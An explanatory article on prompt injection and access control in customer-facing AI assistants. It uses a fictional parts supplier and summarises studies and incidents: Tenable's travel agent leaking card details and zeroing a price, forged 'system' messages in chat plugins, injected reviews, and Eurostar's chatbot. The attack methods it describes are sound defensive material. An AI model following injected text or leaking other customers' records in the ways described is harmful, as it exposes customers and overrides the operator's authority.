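# Prompt injection and access control in customer-facing AI assistants

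## How does a customer-facing assistant work, and where does access control sit in it?

A customer-facing AI assistant is a chat program that a company puts on its website or in its app to answer the public. Its replies are written by a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Simple assistants only answer questions, but many now also look up orders, quote prices, reset accounts and open support tickets. To make this possible, the operator (the company that deploys the assistant) has to connect the model to customer records and internal documents.

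Those records come with rules about who may see or change them. Access control enforces these rules, and companies have used it in ordinary software for decades. Prompt injection, a newer problem named in 2022, is text that causes a language model to follow instructions its operator did not authorise. It becomes an access control problem when an operator writes its access rules into the model's instructions and relies on the model to follow them.

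Security practitioners rank prompt injection as a leading risk. OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation whose lists of software risks many developers use, put it first in its August 2026 list for language-model applications, as it had in earlier editions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to hold these attacks off, so few clear cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger, and the count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

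### A supplier with two rival customers

Tarnfield Components is a fictional supplier of machine parts. Two of its customers, Ashby Pumps and Brandt Hydraulics, compete for the same contracts, and each has negotiated its own prices. Tarnfield keeps these prices in a contract-price table, with one row for each combination of customer and part. One shaft seal has a list price of €40, but Ashby pays €31 and Brandt pays €34. The seal costs Tarnfield €24, and a minimum-margin rule requires at least 20 per cent of any selling price to remain after cost, so the lowest price Tarnfield can accept is €30. Ashby and Brandt would each like to know the other's price and that €30 minimum.

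Tarnfield's assistant quotes prices and answers questions about orders. It has four tools, which are functions the model can call to look up an order, look up a price, issue a quote or open a support ticket. Its system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the conversation. Customers don't normally see it. The instructions are to be polite, to show customers only their own orders and prices, and never to quote below the minimum margin.

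All four tools reach the company's database through one service account, the software identity the assistant uses to access company systems. The developers gave that account permission to read every table because that was the quickest way to get everything working.

### One message, from web page to reply

A buyer at Brandt logs in and asks where order 5512 is and what forty more of the seals would cost.

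Brandt first logs in. The website checks the password and opens a session by storing Brandt's customer number on its own server and giving the browser a long random string. The browser sends this string back with every later message, so ordinary software can identify which customer account the message comes from.

Next, the server assembles the text that the model will read. It starts with the system prompt and a description of each tool, then adds the conversation so far and the new question. It may also do retrieval, which means fetching documents or records and adding them to that text. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes the usual method, in which software turns the question into a list of numbers, finds the stored passages with the most similar numbers, and pastes those in. Similarity doesn't depend on permission, so if an internal pricing memo is in the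 same index as the product manuals, a question about prices will tend to retrieve it unless separate software filters documents by what the user is allowed to see.

The model has no order data yet, so it first writes a tool call, a short structured text that names the order tool and gives 5512 as the argument. The server reads the call, runs the function, queries the database under the service account and adds the result to the text. The model never accesses the database directly. It then runs again on the longer text, calls the price tool in the same way, and writes a reply, which the server passes to the web page.

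Tarnfield's model only fills in arguments for functions that a programmer wrote, but some assistants let the model do more. In Pandora, a test agent that Park built for the security company Trend Micro and describes in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, the model writes the database query itself. One step classifies the customer's question, a second translates it into a query, the database runs the query with no model involved, and the model then summarises the rows.

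*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the tool call as the moment that matters for security, when the model has proposed an action and the surrounding system still has to decide whether to allow it. An operator could put that decision in the function that runs the call or in the database behind it, and could also filter the document search. Tarnfield did none of this. Its only real control is the login, and everything after that depends on a sentence in the system prompt.

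### One sequence of tokens

The system prompt, the customer's question, the retrieved passages and the database rows all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). Special markers show where the operator's text stops and the customer's begins, and developers train models to give the operator's text priority. The markers have some effect, but they don't guarantee that the model will prioritize the operator's text.

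Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much the markers affect the way several models represent text internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each kind of marker and trained simple classifiers to recognise the marker from the model's internal activity. They then ran the classifiers on text whose style and marker disagreed. In one model, when text sounded like a user but carried the marker for tool output, the classifiers assigned an 88 per cent probability to the user and 9 per cent to tool output. Greater confusion also went with more successful attacks in the laboratory. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the classifiers found the least confusion to 70 per cent where they found the most.

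An attacker can exploit this in two ways. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation. In indirect injection, the attacker places it in material the assistant reads later, such as a form entry, a ticket, an e-mail or a web page, and may never open the chat window. In a standard example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. An attacker could use the delivery-instructions box on Tarnfield's order form in the same way.

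Operators often try to add the missing boundary themselves by putting the customer's text between brackets and telling the model to ignore any instructions inside them. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who works out which brackets the operator uses can type the closing one, so that whatever they write next appears to be outside the brackets. This works because the brackets are just text in the same sequence as the customer's message.

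### Where the comparison with SQL injection helps, and where it fails

Web developers will recognize that trick from SQL injection, which has been around for nearly thirty years. Programs query most company databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written web page builds its query by pasting the customer's text into a line of SQL. If someone types a closing quotation mark followed by SQL of their own, the database runs what they typed as part of the command.

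A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The program first sends the query with a blank for the order number. The database works out the structure of the command before it takes in the value for the blank, so the value can't change the command. The database only compares whatever the customer typed with the order numbers on file.

The comparison with SQL injection is useful up to a point. In both cases, a system treats a stranger's data as an instruction, and the developer should distrust every field a stranger can fill in. But the comparison can also lead people to expect a cure soon, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about this in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C writes that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". The model has no stage at which it fixes the command before taking in the data.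 It predicts the next token from all the text so far, including both the system prompt and any line in a delivery note.

Training a model to favour its instructions, marking the data sections and screening for suspicious text can each make an attack harder. David C sees them all as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. This is an unproven judgement about how current models work, but operators designing an assistant today have no equivalent of the parameterised query for prompts.

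The SQL comparison can mislead in another way. Suppose Tarnfield's order tool uses parameterised queries, as it should. If the model requests order 5512, that value can't turn into a command. But if 5512 is Ashby's order, the query is still well formed and the database returns Ashby's order. Parameterised queries stop data from being run as commands, but they don't check whose data is being requested.

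### Whose rights does the assistant use?

Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation then decides what that person may see or do. Surapani and colleagues keep the two apart because they fail differently: a system can identify exactly which agent sent a request and still have no grounds for letting that agent act on a particular person's behalf.

Tarnfield authenticates Brandt's buyer properly, but the buyer's identity never reaches the database. The database receives a query from the service account and correctly confirms that this account may read the orders table. It should have checked the buyer's permissions instead.

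Computer scientists have long called this the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic case, in which a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) had the right to write usage statistics into a protected directory. A user without that right asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the billing file in that directory as the destination. The compiler opened the file with its own rights and overwrote it.

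The paper then states the general case. A privilege is a pair $(o, r)$, an object and a right over it. A deputy $D$ is confused when the user $U$ lacks $(o, r)$, $D$ has it, and $D$ exercises it as a consequence of a request from $U$. At Tarnfield, $U$ is Brandt's buyer, $D$ is the assistant, $o$ is Ashby's row in the contract-price table and $r$ is the right to read it. The definition doesn't require anyone to fake an identity or even to mean harm. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a logged-in employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database and the agent does, so an agent that complies is a confused deputy.

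Developers know how to prevent this in ordinary programs. It is harder with a language model, and *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) explains why. In many services, a caller $p$ names a customer $t$, and the service returns $t$'s rows if $t$ belongs to $\mathcal{E}(p)$, the set of customers whose data $p$ may read. This works as long as the caller's program code determines $t$, because an outsider can't rewrite the code. When a model supplies $t$, the value is sampled from a probability distribution that depends on everything in the model's context, including any text an outsider put there. One successful injection can then expose the data of every customer in $\mathcal{E}(p)$, which for Tarnfield's service account means all of the company's customers.

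### A rule in the prompt and a check in the database

"Show customers only their own orders" is a prompt-level rule, a restriction that exists only as an instruction to the model. An enforced check is a restriction that ordinary software applies, whatever the model writes. For the order tool, the enforced version takes one extra line in the query:

```
SELECT status, delivery_date
FROM orders
WHERE order_no = ?       -- from the model's tool call
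  AND customer_no = ?    -- from the login session
```

The second blank enforces access control because its value comes from the session that the website opened at login, and the model cannot change that session. Brandt's buyer can trick the model into requesting Ashby's order, but the database will find no matching row, so the model will have none of the order's details to reveal.

If the only protection is instead the sentence in the prompt, the service account fetches Ashby's order, the server adds it to the text the model reads, and the model is supposed to leave it out of the reply. It usually does. A prompt-level rule works well enough when a customer mistypes an order number, and for things like tone or staying on topic there is often no practical alternative. But it is poor protection against someone who is deliberately trying to get another customer's data.

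Park demonstrated this failure in the laboratory on Pandora. The agent's prompts explicitly barred ordinary users from certain tables, and a plain request for employee records failed. The request succeeded once Park surrounded it with invented examples that paired the logged-in user's name with the restricted data. This single demonstration shows that an explicit rule in the prompts can fail, but not how often, and Pandora was Park's own test agent rather than a live product.

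Developers can end up with the weak design by default. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let the operator choose which tools the model can call, but by default none of them checks whether a particular call, with the values the model put into it, is allowed. The software may confirm that a refund's destination looks like an account number, then send the money without checking that this account is owed anything. A developer can add the missing check but has to remember to do so. The audit covered only source code and attacked no live system.

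OWASP files this kind of fault under "excessive agency", which covers the damage a model's wrong or manipulated output can cause when the model has too many functions, too many permissions or too much independence. The entry rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list. The previous edition's entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, describes a fault much like Tarnfield's, in which a tool meant to read one user's files connects through a privileged account that can open everyone's. OWASP advises there that each tool should run with the rights of the user it serves, and that the systems behind the tool should decide what is allowed. In the 2026 edition, it tells designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions. David C, writing for the NCSC, takes a similar position and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do.

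Tarnfield's minimum-margin rule is harder to move into software than its rule about orders. Software can check every formal quote against the €30 floor before it goes out. But the model can also type a price into an ordinary chat reply, which reaches the customer without passing through a database query where the rule could be enforced.

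## Why does the risk of a leak rise when the assistant faces customers?

Suppose Tarnfield gives its own sales staff a second copy of the assistant, with the same model, tools and service account. A given injection is about as likely to work on either copy, but the customers' copy is more likely to leak because of who uses it and how. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar distinction between agents inside an organisation, which can become insider threats, and agents that deal with the public, which are more exposed to untrusted input.

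### The same assistant, inside and outside

Only employees type into the staff copy, but anyone with a trade account can type into the customers' copy, and many websites don't even require an account. Strangers can also reach the assistant through indirect injection. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, studied 17 ready-made chatbot plugins that mostly small organisations add to their websites. Fifteen of them can copy text from the site for the chatbot to use in its answers, and they don't separate the company's product descriptions from customer reviews. The researchers picked 100 online shops at random among users of the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed reviews, and when the researchers asked those chatbots harmless questions about customers' complaints, 13 answered with details from the reviews. The researchers planted no instructions on these live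 sites, but an attacker could have put one in a review.

An employee logs in under a name the company knows and could lose their job for attacking the assistant. Brandt's buyer also logs in and has some reason to behave, but an anonymous visitor has much less. Operators also leave out the login by accident. Microsoft (2026) lists ten configuration mistakes that it keeps finding in companies' agents, with fixes for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents with little or no code. One mistake is letting people use an agent without logging in, sometimes because somebody switched the login off for testing. A login lets the operator limit how often each person can try an injection and block anyone who is clearly attacking, though it doesn't stop the injection itself.

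The risk of a leak depends on the gap between what the assistant can read and what the person asking is allowed to read. That gap can be wider for customers even though the staff copy may well have access to more data. Tarnfield's salespeople are already allowed to see the contract-price table, so an injection that prints it gives them nothing new. The same printout would show Brandt every price that Ashby pays. Microsoft describes a shortcut that widens this gap, in which the agent runs under the credentials of the person who built it, so every user inherits that person's permissions.

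Misuse is also harder to spot on the public side. Customers often send confused or off-topic messages, and an attack can look like one of them. Records may also be incomplete. Kaya and colleagues found that in 13 of the 15 plugins that copy website text, the owner's dashboard shows the question and the reply but not the passages the chatbot retrieved. An owner who noticed a strange answer couldn't trace it to the review that caused it.

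But companies don't necessarily watch their internal assistants any better. Microsoft's main example is a help-desk agent whose builder connects it to customer data, then turns off the login because they assume only colleagues will use it. Microsoft writes that such agents go live without an alert or a review.

### What repetition does to a small chance

The public also gets more attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

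$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1 per cent, an employee who tries five times has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through. After 300 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 95 per cent, and the operator faces the same risk if those attempts come from 300 different people. Simon Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls stopping 99 per cent of attacks a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will find the one in a hundred that gets through.

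Real attempts are not independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can overstate or understate the risk. Nobody knows $p$ for a particular assistant either, and an average over many assistants is a poor substitute. Suppose an attempt succeeds one time in ten against ten of 100 assistants and never against the other 90. The average success rate is 1 per cent. After 300 attempts on each, an attacker has almost certainly broken the ten weak assistants and none of the others, so the share broken is 10 per cent, not the 95 per cent calculated from the average.

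Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. The data came from other researchers, who had sent 159 harmful requests to several leading models many times. The formula fitted the results for each request. The average success rate across all the requests rose more slowly, because a few almost never succeeded.

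Tests of prompt injection show the same thing. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a benchmark in which attackers got through to OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol on 3.1 per cent of single attempts and 20 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. The formula would give about 38 per cent. In another laboratory test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 computer tasks that Opus 5 was doing, and 0.54 per cent of all attempts succeeded. At that rate, independent attempts would have broken about nine of the tasks, but all of the roughly 15 successes were on one task. An operator whose assistant does something similar to that task therefore can't rely on the low average.

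An attacker who reads a refusal can change the wording and try again, so the hundredth attempt may have a much better chance of causing a leak than the first. The security company Quarkslab got many refusals before the assistant it was testing leaked information. A public assistant suits this trial and error because it answers every message. An outsider who attacks an employee's assistant by e-mail usually can't see the replies, which go to the employee.

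Repeated attempts also carry a risk for the attacker. Anthropic points out that each further attempt raises the chance of detection, and that real attackers rarely get many attempts at a system they know well. In a public challenge that Willison (2026) describes, some 2,000 people sent 6,000 e-mails to a test assistant to try to extract a secret. None succeeded, although the stated defence was a few written rules in the prompt. The volume of messages also got the assistant's Google account suspended. If each e-mail had independently had even a 0.05 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one succeeding would have been 95 per cent. The result is good evidence that current models can resist many ordinary attackers, but weaker evidence about one skilled attacker. Willison still advises against any design in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

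### Private data, untrusted content and an outward channel

A prompt injection can succeed without any data being stolen. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker take data: the assistant has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it has an outward channel, meaning any route by which data can leave. If any one is missing, the attacker has no private data to take, no way to give the assistant instructions, or no way to get the data out.

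Support work tends to give an assistant private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. To say where an order is, the assistant needs order records. It has to read what the customer writes, and often old tickets and attachments too. Then it has to reply, and perhaps send a confirmation e-mail. Quoting is similar, but the private data are negotiated prices, costs and margins, and the untrusted content may include a customer's own specification or request form. Willison adds that outward channels are easy to overlook, because a link for the user to click or a request to load an image can also send data out.

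Willison usually advises removing one of the three, and he thinks the outward channel is generally the easiest. That works for an employee's assistant, where an outside attacker needs the data sent to them, but not against direct injection on a customer-facing assistant, where the attacker is the customer and the outward channel is the reply. Tarnfield's assistant has to reply, so Tarnfield has to restrict the private data instead, giving the model only records that the current customer may see. Blocking links and images still helps against indirect injection, where an innocent customer reads the reply and the attacker needs another way to collect the data.

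Meta has turned the three conditions into a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The first two, untrusted input and access to private data, are much like Willison's, but the third covers changing things as well as communicating externally. This matters for customer service because an attacker can do harm without extracting any data, for example by getting an assistant to approve a refund. One of Meta's examples is a public-facing travel assistant, which has the first two properties and so has to limit the third.

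### How many agents can strangers reach?

Researchers have found many Copilot Studio agents online, though they have counted different things. *Pwn the Enterprise*, notes on a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, reports more than 3,500 that an outsider could find on the internet. Zenity's *Agentic Recon* reports that the company had found tens of thousands by January 2026. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, found them by guessing their web addresses, which follow a predictable pattern. The server's response shows whether an agent is open to anyone, requires a login or doesn't exist.

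The newer figure includes agents behind a login, so it doesn't show a tenfold rise in open ones. More usefully, *Total Recon*, a summary of a conference talk by two Zenity researchers, reports that among tens of thousands of publicly accessible agents on several platforms, thousands required no authentication (Efrat and Ben Chaim, 2026). Zenity also notes that Copilot Studio agents used to be public by default and that Microsoft has since made a login the default.

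Zenity found sensitive data in some live customer-facing agents, though it acknowledges that being easy to find is not itself a flaw in a customer assistant. One agent held a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company, and Zenity's *Mapping the AI Attack Surface Before You Touch It* shows a file of personal data that another agent, built with an OpenAI tool, gave out. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a scan by the security company Intruder found over 90 exposed chatbot and workflow installations in sectors including government, marketing and finance. The article warned that access to a connected bot often means access to everything the bot connects to.

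eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* reports that over 294,000 internet addresses expose one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025, but that category is far wider than customer assistants. Kaya and colleagues counted websites with one of the 17 chatbot plugins they studied and found 10,417 in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. When they checked 200 of the August 2024 sites by hand, only 125 had a working chatbot. None of these counts measures how many public assistants can reach customer records, which is needed to estimate the risk.

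### When the internal assistant is the bigger risk

Probably only a small share of chatbots on small websites can use tools. In April 2025, two months after the most popular plugin introduced tools, Kaya and colleagues found 144 chatbots with a tool switched on among about 7,600 sites using that plugin. Only 42 had a custom tool, for jobs such as tracking an order or passing the customer to a person. Most of the rest could do little more than repeat what was already on the website. The study left out more expensive services such as Zendesk and Intercom, so the share of chatbots with tools could be quite different among bigger companies.

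An employee's assistant may also read outside text, and it may have access to far more data than a customer-facing one. *Pwn the Enterprise* describes a researchers' attack on ChatGPT connected to a user's Google Drive. The attacker needed only the victim's e-mail address, and the hijacked assistant searched the Drive for access keys and sent them out. OpenAI has since blocked that injection. Dave Gerry, who runs Bugcrowd, a company that sells security services, told Axios in *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* that agents will become the main target for attackers because people have given them "the crown jewels". He expects most of these attacks to hit companies, where most agents run. Limiting the chat to employees doesn't protect such an agent if it still reads what the public sends.

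### From a help-page bot to an agent that can change accounts

It therefore helps to sort assistants by what they can access as well as by who can talk to them. Each kind in the table below can do everything the kinds above it can.

| Kind of assistant | What it can reach | What a successful injection could yield |
|---|---|---|
| Help-page bot | Published pages | A false or embarrassing answer, or the system prompt |
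| Document bot | Internal manuals and memos | Anything in the document index, such as a pricing memo |
| Record-lookup assistant | Orders, prices and contact details | Other customers' records |
| Assistant that acts | Quotes, tickets and e-mails | A quote below the minimum margin, or data sent to an outside address |
| Account agent | Logins, account details and refunds | Somebody else's account, or money |

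The table ranks the possible damage, but its likelihood depends on the controls. A record-lookup assistant whose database checks the customer number can be safer than a document bot with the wrong folder in its index. An operator can move down the table without noticing, because each new tool looks like a small convenience. Tarnfield's developers probably think of their assistant as a way to look up orders, but it can also issue quotes, and a customer may try to hold the company to one.

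## How can a typed message get past an access control?

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes how researchers at the security company built a travel-booking assistant in Copilot Studio, then used typed messages to make it reveal other customers' credit card details and cut the price of a trip to zero. This was a laboratory demonstration with invented data, so it can't show how common such faults are, and the post ends by recommending a Tenable product. But the researchers describe each step in enough detail to work out which control was missing, and testers have found similar faults in live systems.

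### Tenable's travel assistant

The researchers kept the reservations in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing files and lists within a company, and filled them with fake names and card numbers. The assistant's three tools each ran a SharePoint action. They let it create a reservation, fetch one to send the customer a summary, and update one when the dates or the number of guests changed. It could also look up extras, such as spa days and private tours, and their current prices in a knowledge base.

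The assistant's system prompt required it to verify the customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking, according to KBI.Media's *Tenable Research Finds No-Code Agentic AI Can Be Used for Financial Fraud*, which reproduces Tenable's press release. Tenable doesn't describe any software that could verify identity. The model had to judge the customer's identity from the conversation, where customers can type whatever they like about themselves.

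The testers first asked the assistant which tools it had, and it refused to say. They then sent a variant of a known injection, worded as if it were part of the assistant's own instructions, and got a list describing every action it could take. It is hard to say which control was missing. A model has to read the descriptions of its tools to use them, so they are always in the text it might repeat. Operators should probably assume that outsiders can learn what the tools are. The list did no damage by itself, but the testers learned from it that the assistant could fetch and update reservations.

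The testers then tried to get customer records. SharePoint has one action that fetches a single item and another that fetches several, and Tenable gave the assistant only the first, so that customers would see one reservation at a time. But when the testers asked for reservations 23 to 25 in one message, having picked the numbers at random, the model called the tool once for each number and replied with the card details for all three. The one-item limit applied to each call, and nothing limited the number of calls. More importantly, no software checked whether a reservation belonged to the person asking for it, so somebody could have retrieved the whole list by asking for each number in turn.

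Tenable's accounts differ on whether this step needed an injection. Its post, the more detailed account, describes a straightforward prompt with "no tricks, no hacks", while its press release says the researchers "coerced the agent into bypassing identity verification". Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* also attributes the leak to an injection. Tenable doesn't say whether the testers were still in the conversation where the earlier injection had worked, which might have made the model more compliant.

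In the last step, the testers sent a message that Tenable calls a prompt injection, and the model used the update tool to change the reservation's price from $1,000 to $0. The tool was meant for changing dates and guests, but the permission to edit a reservation covered every field, including the price. Tenable could have prevented this by restricting the tool to dates and guests, or by having ordinary software calculate the price. Tenable doesn't report trying a plain request first, so the injection may not have been necessary. In a real business, the loss would also depend on whether the payment system used that field to set the charge.

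### Four failure points

The experiment suggests four faults that an operator can look for in any assistant with tools:

1. The rule is only in the prompt.
2. The service account can reach more than the customer may see or change.
3. The model chooses which record to open.
4. A write permission covers fields that the customer should not change.

Tarnfield's assistant has the first three faults, and also the fourth if its quote tool accepts any price the model writes. The faults make each other worse. Enforcing a rule only in the prompt does limited harm when the account behind the tools can read only the current customer's orders.

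Tenable doesn't say whose credentials its assistant used to reach SharePoint. In Copilot Studio, builders can choose between the user's credentials and their own. Using the builder's credentials is a shortcut that gives every user the builder's permissions. Microsoft leaves both options on by default, though an administrator can switch either off. Microsoft advises using the builder's credentials only for low-risk jobs such as looking up a weather forecast, and the user's wherever data belongs to particular people.

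That advice is easier to follow for employees than for customers. Employees already have accounts on the company's SharePoint, each with its own permissions. A travel company's customers usually have no such account, so the assistant has to use one of the company's accounts to reach the reservations. The company then needs to program the tool or the database to limit the assistant to one customer's reservations.

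The third fault, which web developers call an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), is much older than language models. It occurs when a website fetches whatever record number a visitor supplies without checking that the visitor may see that record, so changing a number in the web address opens somebody else's account. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes the chatbot version, in which someone with no direct access to the order system asks the model for a record in ordinary language, and the model builds the request.

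Copilot Studio's defaults make this fault easy to introduce. Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents* explains that the model fills in a tool's inputs from the conversation unless the builder supplies a fixed value, a variable or a formula. For a customer number, the safe choice would be a variable that the login sets. The builder can also make the agent ask the user for confirmation before it runs a tool, which Microsoft recommends for sensitive work but leaves off by default. Confirmation could save an honest customer from a mistake, but it would not stop Brandt's buyer, who would confirm a request for Ashby's order.

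A model can also choose the wrong record when nobody is attacking it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents in a simulated shop where a search matched two customers. When the search showed only the wrong one, many agents changed that customer's account and leaked its data. Showing every match reduced both problems, although a partly masked list still revealed the other customer's street name. A better fix was a search that took the street from the user and checked it on the server. The agents then completed nearly as many tasks as when there was only one matching customer, and a truthful user could not cause either problem. A dishonest user who knew the other customer's street could still pass the check by typing it in.

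For the fourth fault, Tenable recommends limiting an agent's write access to specific fields, even if the company has to split up its data. A travel company could move prices to a separate list that the assistant can read but not edit.

### When the browser supplies the conversation

Tenable's testers wrote as ordinary customers, and the model received their messages with a marker showing that they came from a customer. Some chat software lets customers change that marker, as Kaya and colleagues found in their 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy paper on website chatbot plugins.

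The chat software sends the model the whole conversation each time, and the safe place to store that conversation is on a server. Eight of the 17 plugins, which ran on about 8,000 websites, instead had the visitor's browser send it with each new message. Every message in the history is labeled by role: "system" for the operator, "user" for the customer and "assistant" for the model's earlier replies. These plugins passed the history and its labels to the model without checking that they matched the real conversation.

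Customers can edit what their browsers send, so an attacker can add a message that the operator never wrote and label it "system". Ye and colleagues showed that models can misjudge where a text comes from even when its label is correct. In this attack the label is false, so even a model that followed labels perfectly would obey the attacker. Seven of the eight plugins accepted both forged operator messages and forged assistant replies, and the eighth accepted only forged assistant replies. A forged reply falsifies the conversation history, for example by making it look as if the model has already agreed to a request. The plugins' dashboards showed the website's owner no sign of either kind of forgery.

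The researchers measured the effect on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin. When they asked for the system prompt directly, 1 per cent of the chatbots revealed it. With a forged system message the share was 56 per cent, and with a forged reply it was 55 per cent. In total, 219 of the 300 revealed their prompts. Most of these prompts contained little worth hiding, since 76 per cent were minor variations on standard templates.

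The researchers avoided triggering tools on live websites and tried more harmful goals on a simulated shop. In one test, they tried to make a sales chatbot write computer code, which would let an outsider use the model at the shop's expense. In another, the chatbot had a tool for alerting staff on Slack, a workplace messaging service, when a customer mentioned certain topics. They tried to make it post a malicious link in a company-wide channel. The table gives average success rates for the five OpenAI models in the study, each based on 50 attempts.

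| Attacker's goal | Chatbot's system prompt | Sent as the customer | Forged as the assistant | Forged as the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get it to write code | No strict limits on unrelated tasks | 0% | 52% | 98% |
| Get it to write code | Explicit ban on coding | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Post the link on Slack | No strict limits on unrelated tasks | 2% | 4% | 30% |
| Post the link on Slack | Explicit ban on coding | 2% | 36% | 60% |

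The stricter prompt made it much harder to get code out of the chatbot, but it didn't protect the Slack tool, perhaps because sending alerts was already part of the chatbot's job and a rule against unrelated tasks didn't apply. Attacks on the tool succeeded more often with the stricter prompt. Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. In the bottom right cell, three of the five models posted the link every time and the other two never did. Google's three Gemini models posted it every time even when the attacker wrote as an ordinary customer, so attacking them didn't require a forged history.

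Kaya and colleagues reduced these attacks by 40 to 75 per cent by adding warnings to the tool's instructions, such as an order to use only the preset channel. But the model still chose the channel, which is the third failure point. If the developer had written the channel into the tool's code, the attacker could not have changed it.

All of these models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones may well resist typed injections better. I am less confident about forged system messages, which work partly because models are trained to obey their operators.

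The researchers reported the flaw to the developers in October 2024. By December, the developer of the most popular plugin had moved message handling to its server. Another replied that some of its users' workflows relied on modifying messages, and added a log warning for when the plugin detects a forgery. The other six had not fixed the flaw when the researchers wrote up the study.

The most popular plugin also exposed data without any injection. It sent the raw results of tool calls to the visitor's browser. Suppose Tarnfield used such a plugin and its price tool returned the seal's €24 cost along with the price. Even if the model left the cost out of every reply, Brandt's buyer could read it in the browser's network traffic.

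### Reviews with the operator's authority

Chat software can give the same authority to text from a website. A plugin that adds a retrieved passage to the model's input has to label it. The safest label is "tool", because developers train models to give such text little authority. Seven of the plugins used "system" instead. On sites using those plugins, a customer's review could reach the model as though the operator had written it.

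Kaya and colleagues tested the effect on their simulated shop, which sold water bottles. They added a review containing an instruction for the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand, then asked an innocent question about the product. They counted the attack as a success if the chatbot ran the search and showed the customer the links. Although the system prompt instructed the chatbot to stick to its role, across 11 models the attack worked 35 per cent of the time when the software attached the retrieved text to the system prompt, and 6 per cent of the time when it labelled the text "tool".

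Some of the more capable models did worst when the review was in the system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 then ran the search in nine attempts out of ten, but it never did so when the review had the "tool" label. The researchers suggest that such models are better at following whatever the system prompt contains. If they are right, a more capable model won't make up for chat software that mislabels its text, and could make the problem worse.

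### Eurostar checked only the newest message

The train operator Eurostar had a safer design than the plugins but enforced only part of it. The security company Pen Test Partners examined the live customer chatbot under Eurostar's published rules for reporting flaws. Willing (2025), in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, reports that the browser sent the whole conversation with every message, as in the eight plugins, but that Eurostar screened each new message and signed it if it passed. A signature is a code that a server computes from a message with a secret key, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the message.

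The server checked the signature of only the newest message, so the tester, Ross Donald, could make that message harmless and put the injection into an earlier one. The chatbot revealed its system prompt and the name of the model it ran on. Kaya and colleagues recommend signatures as one remedy for forged histories, but signatures work only if the server checks every message it receives.

Donald says that the injection did not expose other users' data. City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports that the testers did not try to reach other people's conversations, and quotes Eurostar as saying that the chatbot had no access to other systems. The defences in the chat had already failed, so if Eurostar is right, customers' data stayed safe because the chatbot wasn't connected to it.

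Donald also got the chatbot to return web code, which ran in the chat window but affected only Donald's own browser. The server accepted made-up conversation numbers, so an attacker might have been able to place such code in another customer's chat, but nobody tested that. Eurostar has since fixed the flaws.

The immediate risk may have been small, since some AI companies publish their system prompts and an attacker gains little by steering a help bot that has no private data. Donald's main concern was what would happen if Eurostar later let the chatbot handle personal data or account details. An attacker could then use the same forged history to reach the tools that handle that information.

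### A hundred rows without an injection

*Artificial Foolishness* (Black Lantern Security, 2026) describes a chatbot that revealed customer data even though every injection failed. The company found the new chatbot while scanning a client's systems for anything exposed to the internet. It was a development version that should not have been public, so the case doesn't show how a finished customer service chatbot would behave. But it was connected to real customer data and logged every visitor in as an administrator.

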